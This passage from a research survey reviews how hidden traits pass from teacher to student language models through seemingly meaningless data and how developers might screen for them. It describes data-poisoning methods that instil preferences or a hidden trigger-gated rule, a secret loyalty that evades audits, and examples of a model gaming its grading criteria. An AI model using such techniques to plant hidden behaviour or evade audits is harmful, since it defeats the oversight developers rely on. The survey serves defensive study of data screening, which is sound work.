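All of these tests used the student's own weights, but it is less certain that the data were non-semantic. Human reviewers and language models had removed examples with an apparent link to the target, but they can miss faint associations. As the student processed more of an example from the New York data, its activations made the city's name more likely, compared with ordinary data. For Reagan, four examples were enough to raise the predicted rate to 15.6%. A slight change in number frequencies would barely show in four lists, so the method may have picked up traces of meaning.

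Hadley and Gultepe's null result for activations supports the same conclusion. Screening by average activations may work when data have a faint link to the trait, but is unlikely to work on number lists from a steered teacher if those activations contain no sign of the trait.

### Scoring examples with a trait prompt

A screen can also use only the probabilities a model gives to the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a score of this kind for preference data, where each example has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. They describe the trait in a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, and calculate

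$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p(r^+\mid s)}{p(r^+)} - \log\frac{p(r^-\mid s)}{p(r^-)}$$

Every probability also depends on the user's question, which the formula leaves out for simplicity. Suppose the Spanish prompt makes the preferred English answer 1.2 times as likely and the rejected one 1.1 times as likely. The score is then $\log(1.2/1.1)$, or about 0.09. One such example would have almost no effect, but thousands could make a student reply in Spanish.

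The explanation assumes that a model's log probabilities are approximately linear, meaning that the log probability of an answer is roughly the dot product of one vector representing the system prompt and another representing the question and answer. Each example then has a small positive or negative overlap with the trait, and the overlaps add up when a model is trained on many positive examples. If different models represent text in similar ways, examples chosen with one model should also affect another.

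Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the highest-scoring examples from an ordinary preference dataset and trained students on them without the prompt. The students acquired traits such as replying in Spanish, preferring an animal, or behaving like an evil ruler. The effects also passed between model families. Syla and Li (2026) report in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on this work, that the researchers removed examples directly connected to the trait.

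Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment using OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for flattery or for malice. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in OLMo and in four unrelated models. For almost all the students, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt that described the trait. With randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always produced only generic prompts.

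To screen a new dataset, a developer would run the method in reverse by writing a prompt for a feared trait, scoring the dataset, and checking whether it scored unusually high compared with ordinary data. This requires no gradients, activations or teacher's weights, and the scoring model doesn't have to be the student. But the developer must name the trait, so the screen can't find a danger that nobody has thought of.

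The signal in these preference data works on several unrelated models, so the data are not strictly non-semantic. Liu and colleagues used a similar score on number lists, where it worked within one model but not between models. Ordinary preference data may carry links that many models share, while the links in number lists depend much more on the model. Aden-Ali and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning data are often less varied than preference data, which may make selection by score less effective.

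### Projecting examples onto persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a screen in 2025 that uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate its formula for a question $x$ and the answer $y$ in the training data:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

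Here $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the model's activations, and $y'$ is the answer the untrained student would give to the same question. If activation along the malice direction is 5 for the training answer and 3 for the student's own answer, the score is 2. The score subtracts the activation for the student's own answer because training on text the student would have written anyway should change the student little.

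Kowal's team derive the score as a simplified estimate of how training on an example would affect the trait. They start from a gradient-based calculation and remove the parts that take the most computation, including how weight changes from one text affect the activations on another. The links between numbers and animals are effects of this kind, so the simplification could remove the signal that matters most for number lists.

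The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets in which half the examples had visible flaws, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. The researchers scored the examples, removed those with the highest scores, and trained the model on the rest. Persona vectors worked well in screening for malice when the data contained bad medical advice or objectionable opinions. They were less reliable for mathematical mistakes, which have little apparent connection with malice, and methods that kept the gradients did better there.

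In a test on ordinary chat data, Kowal and colleagues used an even simpler screening score that omits the comparison with the student's own answer. Training Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the safest 5% gave a malice score of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions. The data included some openly toxic conversations, so this test also provides little evidence about hidden signals.

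Neither set of tests used number lists or other non-semantic data. The closest evidence is Hadley and Gultepe's activation test, which in effect averaged the persona score over a whole dataset and produced a null result. The test used animal vectors rather than persona vectors, but the result gives little reason to expect that the score would detect traits hidden in numbers.

Screening for openly flawed data also depends somewhat on the student. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that gradient-based influence scores filtered harmful examples best when they came from the model being trained. Scores from other model families still helped, as did a simple rating of how harmful each example looked.

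### How much access to the student helps

The fourth premise is too strong if it covers every dataset with a hidden effect, because one model's probabilities can identify preference data that will change another model. It has better support for number lists. The methods that recovered an animal preference from the lists used gradients, while outside judges and the student's average activations failed. But the teacher, student and screening model in those experiments all had the same base model, so the results can't show whether a close relative of the student would have worked as well.

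Access to the student's gradients and activations has not been enough to predict what it will learn. Coverage failed on masked words in Qwen, the average gradient is useful only with the right candidate vector, and SALVE can recover a preference that the planned training run would not transfer. Developers can use these methods to look for traits worth investigating, but none has yet been shown to have a reliable cutoff for approving an unfamiliar dataset.

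## Training a trial copy and inspecting it

Screens that need no training have to predict how thousands of small effects on the model will add up. A developer can avoid having to predict this by fine-tuning a disposable copy of the student on the suspect data and examining the copy before the real run. If the data pass on a trait, the copy should acquire it. The developer must then recognise the trait, which is hard without knowing what to look for.

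### STIFLE: comparing trials on several datasets

Egan and colleagues designed a method called STIFLE for traits that nobody has named. It relies on a difference between traits and skills. A teacher prompted to love owls has the same prompt whether it writes number lists, code or news summaries, so training on any of these should move the student a similar distance toward owls. The skills a student learns depend much more on the task. The method has five steps:

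1. Have the teacher write several datasets, each for a different task.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on each dataset and subtract the original weights from the final ones. This gives one weight update, $\Delta_j$, per dataset. Each update is the result of a whole training run, not a single gradient step.
3. Average the updates to get $\bar\Delta$.
4. Measure how much the updates vary around this average in every direction. The result is the scatter matrix, $S$.
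5. Divide the average by the variation and scale the result to length 1.

In symbols, the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{|S^{-1}\bar\Delta|}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top$$

where $m$ is the number of datasets. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ does the division for all directions at once.

Suppose that only two directions in the weights matter, one for the trait and one for a skill, and that four trial runs move the weights as follows:

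| Dataset | Movement along the trait | Movement along the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 2 |
| Code | 1.1 | 2 |
| News summaries | 0.9 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 6 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 4 |
| **Variance** | 0.01 | 4 |
| **Mean divided by variance** | 100 | 1 |

The average update points mostly toward the skill, but after the division it points almost entirely toward the trait. The calculation can be done without knowing which direction is the skill and which is the trait.

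Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions. The trait must move the weights more evenly across datasets than any skill does. Its strength must not rise and fall with that of any skill. The datasets must also differ enough for their peculiarities to cancel in the average.

In the proof, unevenness is $\rho$, the variance divided by the square of the mean. At most about $(\rho_{\text{trait}}/\rho_{\text{skill}})^2$ of the result's squared length can point away from the trait. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill, so the limit is 0.16%. The actual share is 0.01%. If the trait had moved the weights by 0, 2, 0 and 2, the mean change would still be 1, but the variance would rise to 1, and the result would point equally toward the trait and the skill.

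Egan and colleagues consider this failure mostly harmless, because a trait that transfers so erratically is unlikely to appear reliably in the student. That is less reassuring for a developer who plans to train mostly on one kind of data. For example, a trait that passes only through code would transfer unevenly across ten tasks but still reach a student trained mainly on code.

The method also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. In the experiments, each calculation used nine updates of about 20 million numbers. With so few updates and so many numbers, there is almost always some direction along which all nine moved by the same amount. That direction might reflect a trait or just a habit of giving short answers, so someone still has to find out what it does.

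### Removing or amplifying the direction

To find out, Egan and colleagues edit a trained copy. If $\Delta$ is the copy's weight update, the edited weights are

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the update's whole component along $\hat u$. Larger values push the weights past their starting point in the opposite direction.

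They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine animal preferences and ten tasks. The teachers continued lists of numbers, colours, first names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals. They also wrote code, solved mathematics problems, answered commonsense questions and summarised news. A judge model removed hints of the animal. For example, it removed every Lionel and Leo from the lists of first names produced by a teacher with a preference for lions. Each trial used a rank-8 adapter and up to 10,000 examples.

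All the tasks passed on preferences, but unevenly. First names passed them on well for all nine animals. News summaries made students name the whale in nearly 100% of their answers but had no effect on their preference for giraffes. This seems to count against the assumption of even transfer, although the share of answers that name an animal is only an indirect measure of how far the weights moved.

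For each task, the researchers estimated the direction from the other nine adapters and used it to edit the tenth. In every case, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the preference, as measured on 5,000 answers. At that value, the student performed its task about as well as before, though the researchers had no suitable measure of performance for code.

For discovering an unknown trait, the larger values of $\alpha$ are more useful:

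| Value of $\alpha$ | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | The preference fades and task performance holds up |
| About 1 to 5 | The preference returns and task performance drops sharply |
| About 5 to 8 | The model mentions the animal in longer answers, even to unrelated questions |
| Above about 8 | The model produces nonsense |

In the third range, a developer could learn about the animal by asking the model for the capital of France. This is odd because these values push the weights away from the trait, so one might expect the model to avoid the animal. Egan and colleagues do not explain why this works.

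The rate of false alarms is unknown because every teacher tested had a trait. Amplifying a direction from a clean teacher's data might also make a model write repeatedly about some topic. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher, which someone who scrapes text from unknown models does not have.

### Scanning for unusually likely tokens

A single trial may be enough if the trait is a preference for one word. Madl gives the trained copy neutral prompts and looks for the token whose probability has risen most abnormally. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a test that wrongly flagged one token in 20 would flag about 2,500 by chance.

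Madl dealt with this by training 30 control students and recording the largest anomaly in each. Madl then set the threshold at the level that only 5% of control students should exceed. The actual false-positive rate was 0.067, equivalent to two of the 30. Across 60 students with a trait, the scan's AUROC was 0.999, even though some of those students gave the favoured word a probability of only about 0.02%.

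These were masked-word traits, on which coverage had done no better than chance in a small Qwen model. In a related test on that model, the scan reached an AUROC of 0.996. The scan's task is easier because masking a word hides it only from the training loss. If the preference transfers, the word becomes measurably more likely in the trained model. The scan also identifies the word, so a developer can edit the output layer to remove the preference.

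Madl then ran the scan on a Gemma student that had become sycophantic, meaning it habitually agreed with users' claims. The scan gave a positive result, but no single token identified the behaviour, and editing the output layer for the most raised tokens did not change the sycophancy. In the same model, a favoured word ranked first in the scan. No single word represents sycophancy, because it depends on how the model responds to a claim.

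An unexplained alarm could still be a reason to reject a dataset. It would be a stronger reason if the developer knew that the control students differed from the trial copy only in the trait, which again requires clean data from the same teacher.

### Comparing activations before and after training

Traits that do not make any one word more likely on neutral prompts may still be visible in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare a fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they average the difference in middle-layer activations across these texts.

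They translate this difference into words in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, then record what the model produces. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever training changed.

One of their models was a cat-loving Qwen student from the original subliminal learning study. The first method produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by mentioning a "cozy cat coffee". An agent built on GPT-5 read these results and, without querying the model, correctly concluded that it had learned to love cats.

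An agent given these results and allowed five questions identified at least the broad subject of training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent allowed 50 questions but not given the results. However, only one of the 33 models had learned its trait subliminally. The others had trained on visible subjects, such as false facts about baking. In the team's tests on models of this kind, mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces.

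This success does not directly contradict Hadley and Gultepe's result, although they got unrelated words from students of prompted teachers. They used other models, measured the change on number lists instead of web text, and translated it differently.

A result from Amjith and colleagues suggests how both could be right. They trained 30 students on number lists from teachers prompted to love an animal or a colour, and measured each student's average shift in activations. For 23 students, the shift pointed most strongly to the right name out of 30 candidates. When the researchers searched 12,688 English words instead, the right word never reached the top ten, because generic words such as "awesome" scored higher. General effects of training were hiding the trait, and once the researchers subtracted what students with other traits had in common, the right word reached the top ten for 26 students.

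In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) use activation differences more narrowly, to check whether the student's activations moved in the direction of the vector that steered its teacher. This check requires having that vector.

### Reading the trait from the weight update

Amjith and colleagues got better results from the weights, with a method that they call a weight lens. For each word $w$, they first find a direction $\tau_w$ in the original model's activations. They take the activations at the end of phrases such as "This is a cat" and subtract the average for other words. They then score the word by

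$$s(w) = \sum_m \big|\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\big|^2$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the LoRA change to one weight matrix and the sum covers the matrices that write directly into the activations in nine layers. A high score means that the update can strongly change the activations along that word's direction. The calculation does not require running the student or having its training data.

The right word ranked first among the 12,688 for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The near misses were close in meaning to the right word, with "kitten" ranking first for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student.

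Asking the students was much less effective than using the weight lens. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much more likely each had become since training, the right one came first for only five students, compared with 25 for the lens. Related answers had often gained more than the right one, such as "hawk" in students of an eagle-loving teacher. Zhao and Zhong found many such cases with colours and cities too, so a developer who tests for one named trait may miss a closely related one.

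Some word will rank first for any update, even one from harmless data. So to detect whether a student had a trait, Amjith and colleagues compared its scores with those of 10 control students. Over English words, this perfectly separated 54 students with a trait from the controls (AUC 1.000).

The lens was much weaker when the teacher's trait was hatred of an animal or colour. For 19 students of such teachers, the hated animal or colour never reached the top ten, and its median rank was 1,033. The top-ranked words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful". In a version of the method that used every layer, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19. Removing that word's direction and repeating the search, up to 20 times, revealed the hated animal or colour in 10 of the 19 students.

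A developer who saw "disgusting" at the top of the list would at least know to look further. It is less clear what the lens would show for sycophancy, since Amjith and colleagues tested only simple, named concepts.

### Why the trial needs the right base model

These methods start the trial from the original model and, in most cases, also measure changes against it. The starting point matters more, because no inspection can find a trait that the copy did not acquire. A developer who planned to train Qwen on numbers from Blank and colleagues' Qwen cat teacher, but ran the trial on OLMo, would have seen almost no change and approved the data.

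Even a trial that starts from the teacher's base can mislead if the real student has a different base. For example, van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer even between Ministral models, so a clean trial on Ministral would provide little evidence about a different student.

The reference model may not have to match as closely. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test with the pretrained model as the reference, instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned. The difference in activations then included all the effects of chat training, but their agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as before. However, these models had learned false facts from documents that stated them. A trait learned from numbers leaves a fainter trace, which might be lost among the effects of chat training.

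STIFLE's updates must all start from the same weights, because subtracting or averaging updates from different models would mix unrelated directions.

### When the copy looks clean

A trial that ends too early can miss a trait. For example, a short trial would have missed the peacock preference that Blank and colleagues studied. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) cites work by Yanagisawa and colleagues in which trait acquisition did not rise steadily during training, so a single check partway through could also miss a trait.

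Chance also affects the result, because training runs vary and a small test can miss a rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in none of 300 independent answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is still about 1%.

A test can also miss a trait because of the form of its questions. In Egan and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on step-by-step reasoning rarely named the favoured animal when asked the standard questions. They named it more often when the question also asked for reasoning in the format of their training data. A developer who used only the standard questions could have concluded that little of the trait had transferred.

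A trait that appears only under a particular condition is even harder to detect. Madl gave a teacher a harmless imitation of a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a prompt contains a trigger. The teacher refused requests marked as restricted unless a secret trigger was present. Its students learned the rule almost perfectly, although Madl had masked the words for accepting and refusing. The token scan flagged the students, but only because words of compliance had become more likely. The scan did not reveal the rule itself, because the neutral prompts never activated it.

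Madl also searched for an artificial prompt that would make the students comply without the trigger. In Gemma, this was unusually hard for the backdoored student, although a hidden tendency to comply might have made it unusually easy. Early in the search, the backdoored student's compliance score was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.78 for clean students, so an auditor would have judged it the safer model. In Qwen, the backdoored student was indistinguishable from clean ones.

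Madl's training prompts contained the trigger, so a careful reader of the data might have noticed it. That will not always be possible. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, transmitted a hidden rule about answering in French through lists of numbers.

A model can also have a hidden aim that shows up in very few conversations. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* describes tests by Lamerton and Roger on a model fine-tuned to have a narrow secret loyalty. Audits limited to questioning the model mostly failed to find this loyalty. A developer with a trial copy can also inspect its weights and activations, but these methods have succeeded mainly on traits that a single word can name, such as animals and colours.

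## How closely the screening model must match the student

Developers want to reuse screening results. A company might test a dataset on a small model and then train a large one on it, or keep an old approval after updating the student or changing its fine-tuning method. The screen might only need to use a model from the same family as the student, or it might need to use the same base model, the exact checkpoint or even the same training settings.

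### Models from the same family or recipe

For number lists, a screening model from the same family as the student is not a close enough match. The cat preference that Blank and colleagues studied barely transferred from Qwen2.5-7B to other sizes of Qwen2.5, so a trial on a smaller Qwen would have cleared data that strongly affected the intended student. Models made with the same recipe are a closer match. Some preferences transferred between the Pythia versions that Tang and colleagues compared, but much more weakly than when the teacher and student were the same model.

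Those experiments depend on a teacher, whose strength can hide differences between students. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did without one. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect 19,990 prompts that ask for the continuation of a number list, and fill the replies with whole numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999.
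2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on all of these lists for one pass.
3. Use that copy's gradients to score every number in the replies by how far training on it should push the model toward a chosen animal, such as the elephant.
4. Go back to the original model and train a new copy on the same lists, but mask some of the numbers, which means leaving them out of the training loss.

The score for number $i$ is

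$$\text{score}_i = g_i \cdot \Big(\hat g_{\text{elephant}} - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a} \hat g_a\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that number, and $\hat g_{\text{elephant}}$ is the average gradient of the loss on the answer "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals, scaled to length 1. The sum is over the same vector computed for each of 16 other animals. If the score is positive, a training step that makes the number more likely should also make "elephant" more likely relative to the other animals.

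Before training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. Masking the 27% of numbers with the lowest scores raised this rate to 80%, averaged over five runs. Masking the same share at random left it near the starting level, and masking the numbers with the highest scores reduced it almost to zero. The same procedure raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. The effect was smaller for animals that the model rarely chose. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6–8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

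The effect is spread across many numbers. Masking only 10% of them raised the elephant rate to 50%, and the rate peaked at 92% when Long and Paulo masked half. When they masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the rate climbed steadily from 1% for the highest-scoring tenth to 50% for the lowest. Divergence tokens, by comparison, make up only a small share of a teacher's output.

The numbers in these lists were uniformly random whichever animal the student came to prefer, because masking changes the loss but not the text. A seller of data does not control the buyer's loss, so this does not threaten a buyer who trains on every number. But it shows that a model's links between numbers and animals can be strong enough to decide its favourite animal, even when no teacher has put a pattern in the data.

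The links also vary by model. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. A gradient score from one run of a recipe may therefore rank the numbers wrongly for another run. This finding is consistent with the weak transfer between Pythia versions, and it is a more direct test of the links because there is no teacher whose preference could vary from pair to pair.

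The method works best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token, probably because a thousand number tokens have many more accidental links than ten digit tokens. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and are unsure why it succeeds. They also chose which numbers to mask to produce a preference, which is easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary dataset.

### The same student before and after training

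A gradient score depends on when a developer computes it, even if the model is the right one. Long and Paulo repeated the experiment with scores from Llama as released instead of from the copy that had already trained on random numbers:

| Share of numbers masked | Elephant rate, scores from the trained copy | Elephant rate, scores from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | about 25–28% |
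| 27% | 80% | about 25–28% |
| 90% | 83% | about 25–28% |

Random masking gave 18–21%, so scores from the untrained model raised the preference by ten points at most. They were better at lowering it, as masking the highest-scoring numbers cut the elephant rate to 12%, 3% and 1% for the same three shares. Lowering a preference may be easier because a push toward any other animal lowers it, while raising it requires outcompeting every other animal.

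The difference may arise because the untrained model still has to learn that the numbers are uniform. Its early gradients would mostly reflect learning this general pattern. The trained copy has already learned it, so its gradients may better represent the rest of the run.

This matters for the screens that need no training, since they also use the student's original weights. In digit networks, Madl's coverage measure predicted transfer almost perfectly from the first training step, but the elephant result suggests that a language model's first step can be unrepresentative of later steps. A trial copy avoids this problem, at least if it trains on the same data for about as long as the real student will.

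The right approach is less clear when the student receives further chat training between the screen and the real run. The links between traits and numbers seemed to persist through such training in the two related OLMo-3 models, but the same lists affected some Pythia checkpoints much more than others. Repeating the screen on the final version of the student would resolve this uncertainty.

### Adapter rank and learning rate

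Two developers can start from identical weights, train on identical lists and get very different results if their training methods differ. The 25,800 cat lists from Feng and colleagues strongly affected a student trained with a rank-1 adapter but barely affected a fully fine-tuned one. An auditor who tested the lists with full fine-tuning would have approved data that could substantially change a model trained with a small adapter.

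Researchers have disagreed about why adapters matter. Nief and colleagues called the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA, partly because each preference seemed to need a suitable rank. Cat preferences passed most strongly at rank 8, eagle, owl and wolf preferences peaked at rank 64, and dolphin preferences did not pass at any rank.

Feng's team traced the weak transfer at low ranks to Nief's use of one learning rate for every rank. Small adapters need much larger learning rates, so the smallest ones had hardly acquired the trait at the shared rate. With tuned rates, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals tested.

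The tuned figures are close to a worst case because, for each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, excluding only rates at which the student stopped writing coherently. A developer who chose the rate for good performance on a task might see less transfer. But a seller or auditor who does not know how a buyer will train has good reason to look at the worst case.

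Newer results are also evidence against the claim that the effect is specific to LoRA. Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, on 100,000 number lists. At rank 8, training raised the log probability of the teacher's preferred answer by an average of 3.87, making it about 48 times as likely. At rank 256, the average rise was 3.42, or about 31 times, and all 12 students shifted toward the teacher's preference. The students fully fine-tuned on the cat-preferring teacher's lists also answered "cat" more often than the original model did. Amjith's students trained on about four times as many lists as Feng's, which had 25,800, and this may explain the strong effect at high ranks.

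A narrower version of Nief's claim still holds, since small adapters make transfer easier when data are limited. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the weight change was enough to recover most of the preference, which may explain why. If the trait needs only one such direction, an adapter with little capacity for anything else will tend to learn it. However, Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on large datasets also transferred the preference, even though the updates did not seem to be this simple, so a narrow update is not required.

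### Penalties and the number of distinct lists

A low rank is one way of restricting how a model can change, which machine-learning researchers call regularisation. A developer might expect regularisation to protect a student from unwanted traits, because it limits side effects in other kinds of fine-tuning. To find out, Feng and colleagues applied two standard penalties to large adapters. After each training step, the penalties shrink every adjustable number $\theta$ in the adapter:

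$$\text{L2:}\quad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\qquad \text{L1:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(\theta)\,\max(|\theta|-\eta\lambda,\,0)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1. The L2 penalty shrinks 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.045. The L1 penalty shrinks 0.5 to 0.4 and sets 0.05 to zero, so only changes that training keeps reinforcing remain.

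With 10,000 lists and no penalty, students with rank-256 adapters barely acquired the preference for cats. With either penalty at a well-chosen strength, they acquired it at least about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student. Feng's team used severe penalties, with L2 strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 compared with a common default of 0.01, so ordinary settings may have little effect. Still, a developer could not make a suspicious dataset safe just by keeping the student closer to its original weights.

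The same was true of preference data selected by the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues. Students train on such data with direct preference optimisation, where a setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the student is held near the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the students barely acquired a preference for owls. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference at every adapter size and under full fine-tuning.

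More data also made transfer stronger. With 10,000 lists, only low-rank adapters acquired the cat preference well, but with 500,000, adapters of every rank did. Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students still had a weaker preference than those that had seen 25,800 different lists twice. Screening a small sample of a large dataset can therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on, even if the sample is representative.

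Feng and colleagues suggest that all three results come from a bias toward simple solutions. A student with few lists and many adjustable numbers can memorise individual lists. When memorising becomes harder, the student does better by learning whatever made the teacher's lists unusual, and a liking for cats is a simple way to reproduce those unusual features.

If this is right, no single setting is safest. A more complicated trait might need a larger adapter, and a rank that transfers a favourite animal well could be too low to transfer a hidden rule. In the digit networks, transfer was strongest at ranks of 8 to 64 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. Feng's team has only preliminary results for complex traits in language models, so a trial at rank 1 may be a good worst-case test for favourite animals but not for more dangerous behaviour.

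### The choice of optimiser

The teams also disagree about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam.

Feng and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training data. They trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps using SGD with a much larger learning rate than usual. The students acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Students trained with AdamW acquired it even from the repeated lists. A trial with SGD could therefore clear a dataset that would pass on its trait to a student trained with AdamW.

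This does not fully explain the dispute, because Nief's team generated only 10,000 lists for each dataset. Differences in learning rate or in the lists may explain the rest. In any case, training with SGD can transfer traits, so using an unusual optimiser does not reliably prevent transfer.

### System prompts and fresh batches of data

A trial must also match the real run in the text that surrounds the training examples. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher under three different system prompts, then asked about favourite animals under each of them. One prompt was Qwen's default, which introduces the model as Qwen. Another had the same wording but called the model ChatGPT, and the third was empty. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. With rank-8 adapters, the students named it this often:

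| System prompt in training | Asked under the Qwen prompt | Asked under the empty prompt | Asked under the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. Students tested under a prompt they had not trained with named it about 13% of the time under the empty prompt and about 18% under the ChatGPT prompt, whichever prompt they had trained with. These may just be the model's ordinary rates under those two prompts.

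A developer who tested this student only under Qwen's default prompt would have seen the wolf become less popular and might have concluded that the data were harmless. The trait could then appear when a company using the model writes its own system prompt. In a careful trial, the developer would train with the planned prompt, then test under that prompt and several others.

The form of the question can also hide a transferred trait. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal when they write stories or give everyday advice.

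Screening one batch of data may not show that the next is safe, even if the teacher and its prompt stay the same. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the lists affected transfer much more than the seed used for training. Each batch is a different sample of the teacher's tendencies, and some samples evidently carry the trait much better than others. A developer who keeps buying lists from one supplier would therefore have to screen each delivery.

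### Other data in the training mixture

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that screening each data source separately can fail badly, because examples with almost no effect on their own can become effective when a developer adds clean data. This matters because companies usually combine data from several sources and would naturally screen each one separately.

In one experiment, a teacher instructed to answer in German wrote number lists in reply to prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained only on these lists never answered in German. Clarke's team then added clean lists, which the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name. The student now answered in German to as many as 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the German teacher's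 lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

The effect extends to harmful traits and to data without a hidden signal. Clarke and colleagues also used examples in which a model games its grading criteria under a system prompt telling it to. A student trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions, about the same as the untrained model. When the team mixed in the untrained model's own answers to other tasks, given under an ordinary system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The increase appeared only under the prompt to game the criteria, so testing under the ordinary prompt would not have shown it.

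Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the German teacher's lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the teacher's odd choices of numbers. The student tends to link those choices to the task, so nothing carries over to conversation. Clean lists include the task without those choices, which leaves the name as the explanation. The student then behaves differently whenever the name appears.

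A screen computed from the untrained student's gradients would probably miss the change. If a share $f$ of the examples comes from the suspect source, the average gradient over the mixture is

$$g_{\text{mix}} = f\,g_{\text{suspect}} + (1-f)\,g_{\text{clean}}$$

The original model generated the clean answers, and a model's expected gradient on faithful samples of its own output is zero. At the start of training, $g_{\text{clean}}$ is therefore zero apart from noise and the effects of filtering. Adding clean data shortens the average gradient without changing its direction, so a cosine such as coverage stays the same. The clean examples change the gradient's direction only after the student has diverged from the original model, when they pull it back toward that model on prompts without the name. This argument is algebraic and has not been tested by experiment, but it suggests that a developer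 who suspects such an interaction needs a trial run on the complete mixture.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often ordinary mixtures behave this way. The effect occurred only when a feature marked the suspect examples and was missing from the clean ones. Real data from different suppliers often have such features, for example a standard system prompt or a distinctive format. Other additions can weaken the trait, as mixing in unrelated instructions did in these experiments.

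### Which results carry over

A screen can indicate whether the data contain traces of a trait or predict whether a particular student will acquire it, and these uses need different degrees of match between the screening model and the student. The prompt-recovery method of Hu and colleagues can find traces even when the planned training would not pass the trait on. Finding them requires a suitable model, but the result should still hold if the adapter, optimiser or penalty changes. A prediction about a particular student is much less likely to hold after such a change, because it concerns one training run.

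The table covers predictions of that second kind. "No" means that at least one experiment found a large change in the outcome. Other datasets may be less sensitive.

| What changes after the screen | Evidence | Does the prediction carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another developer | Qwen and OLMo students learned almost nothing from each other's number lists, but preference data chosen with OLMo changed four unrelated models | Usually not for number lists; often for selected preference data |
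| Model size within a family | Other sizes of Qwen2.5 gained at most 0.7 points, compared with 65.7 for the teacher's size | No |
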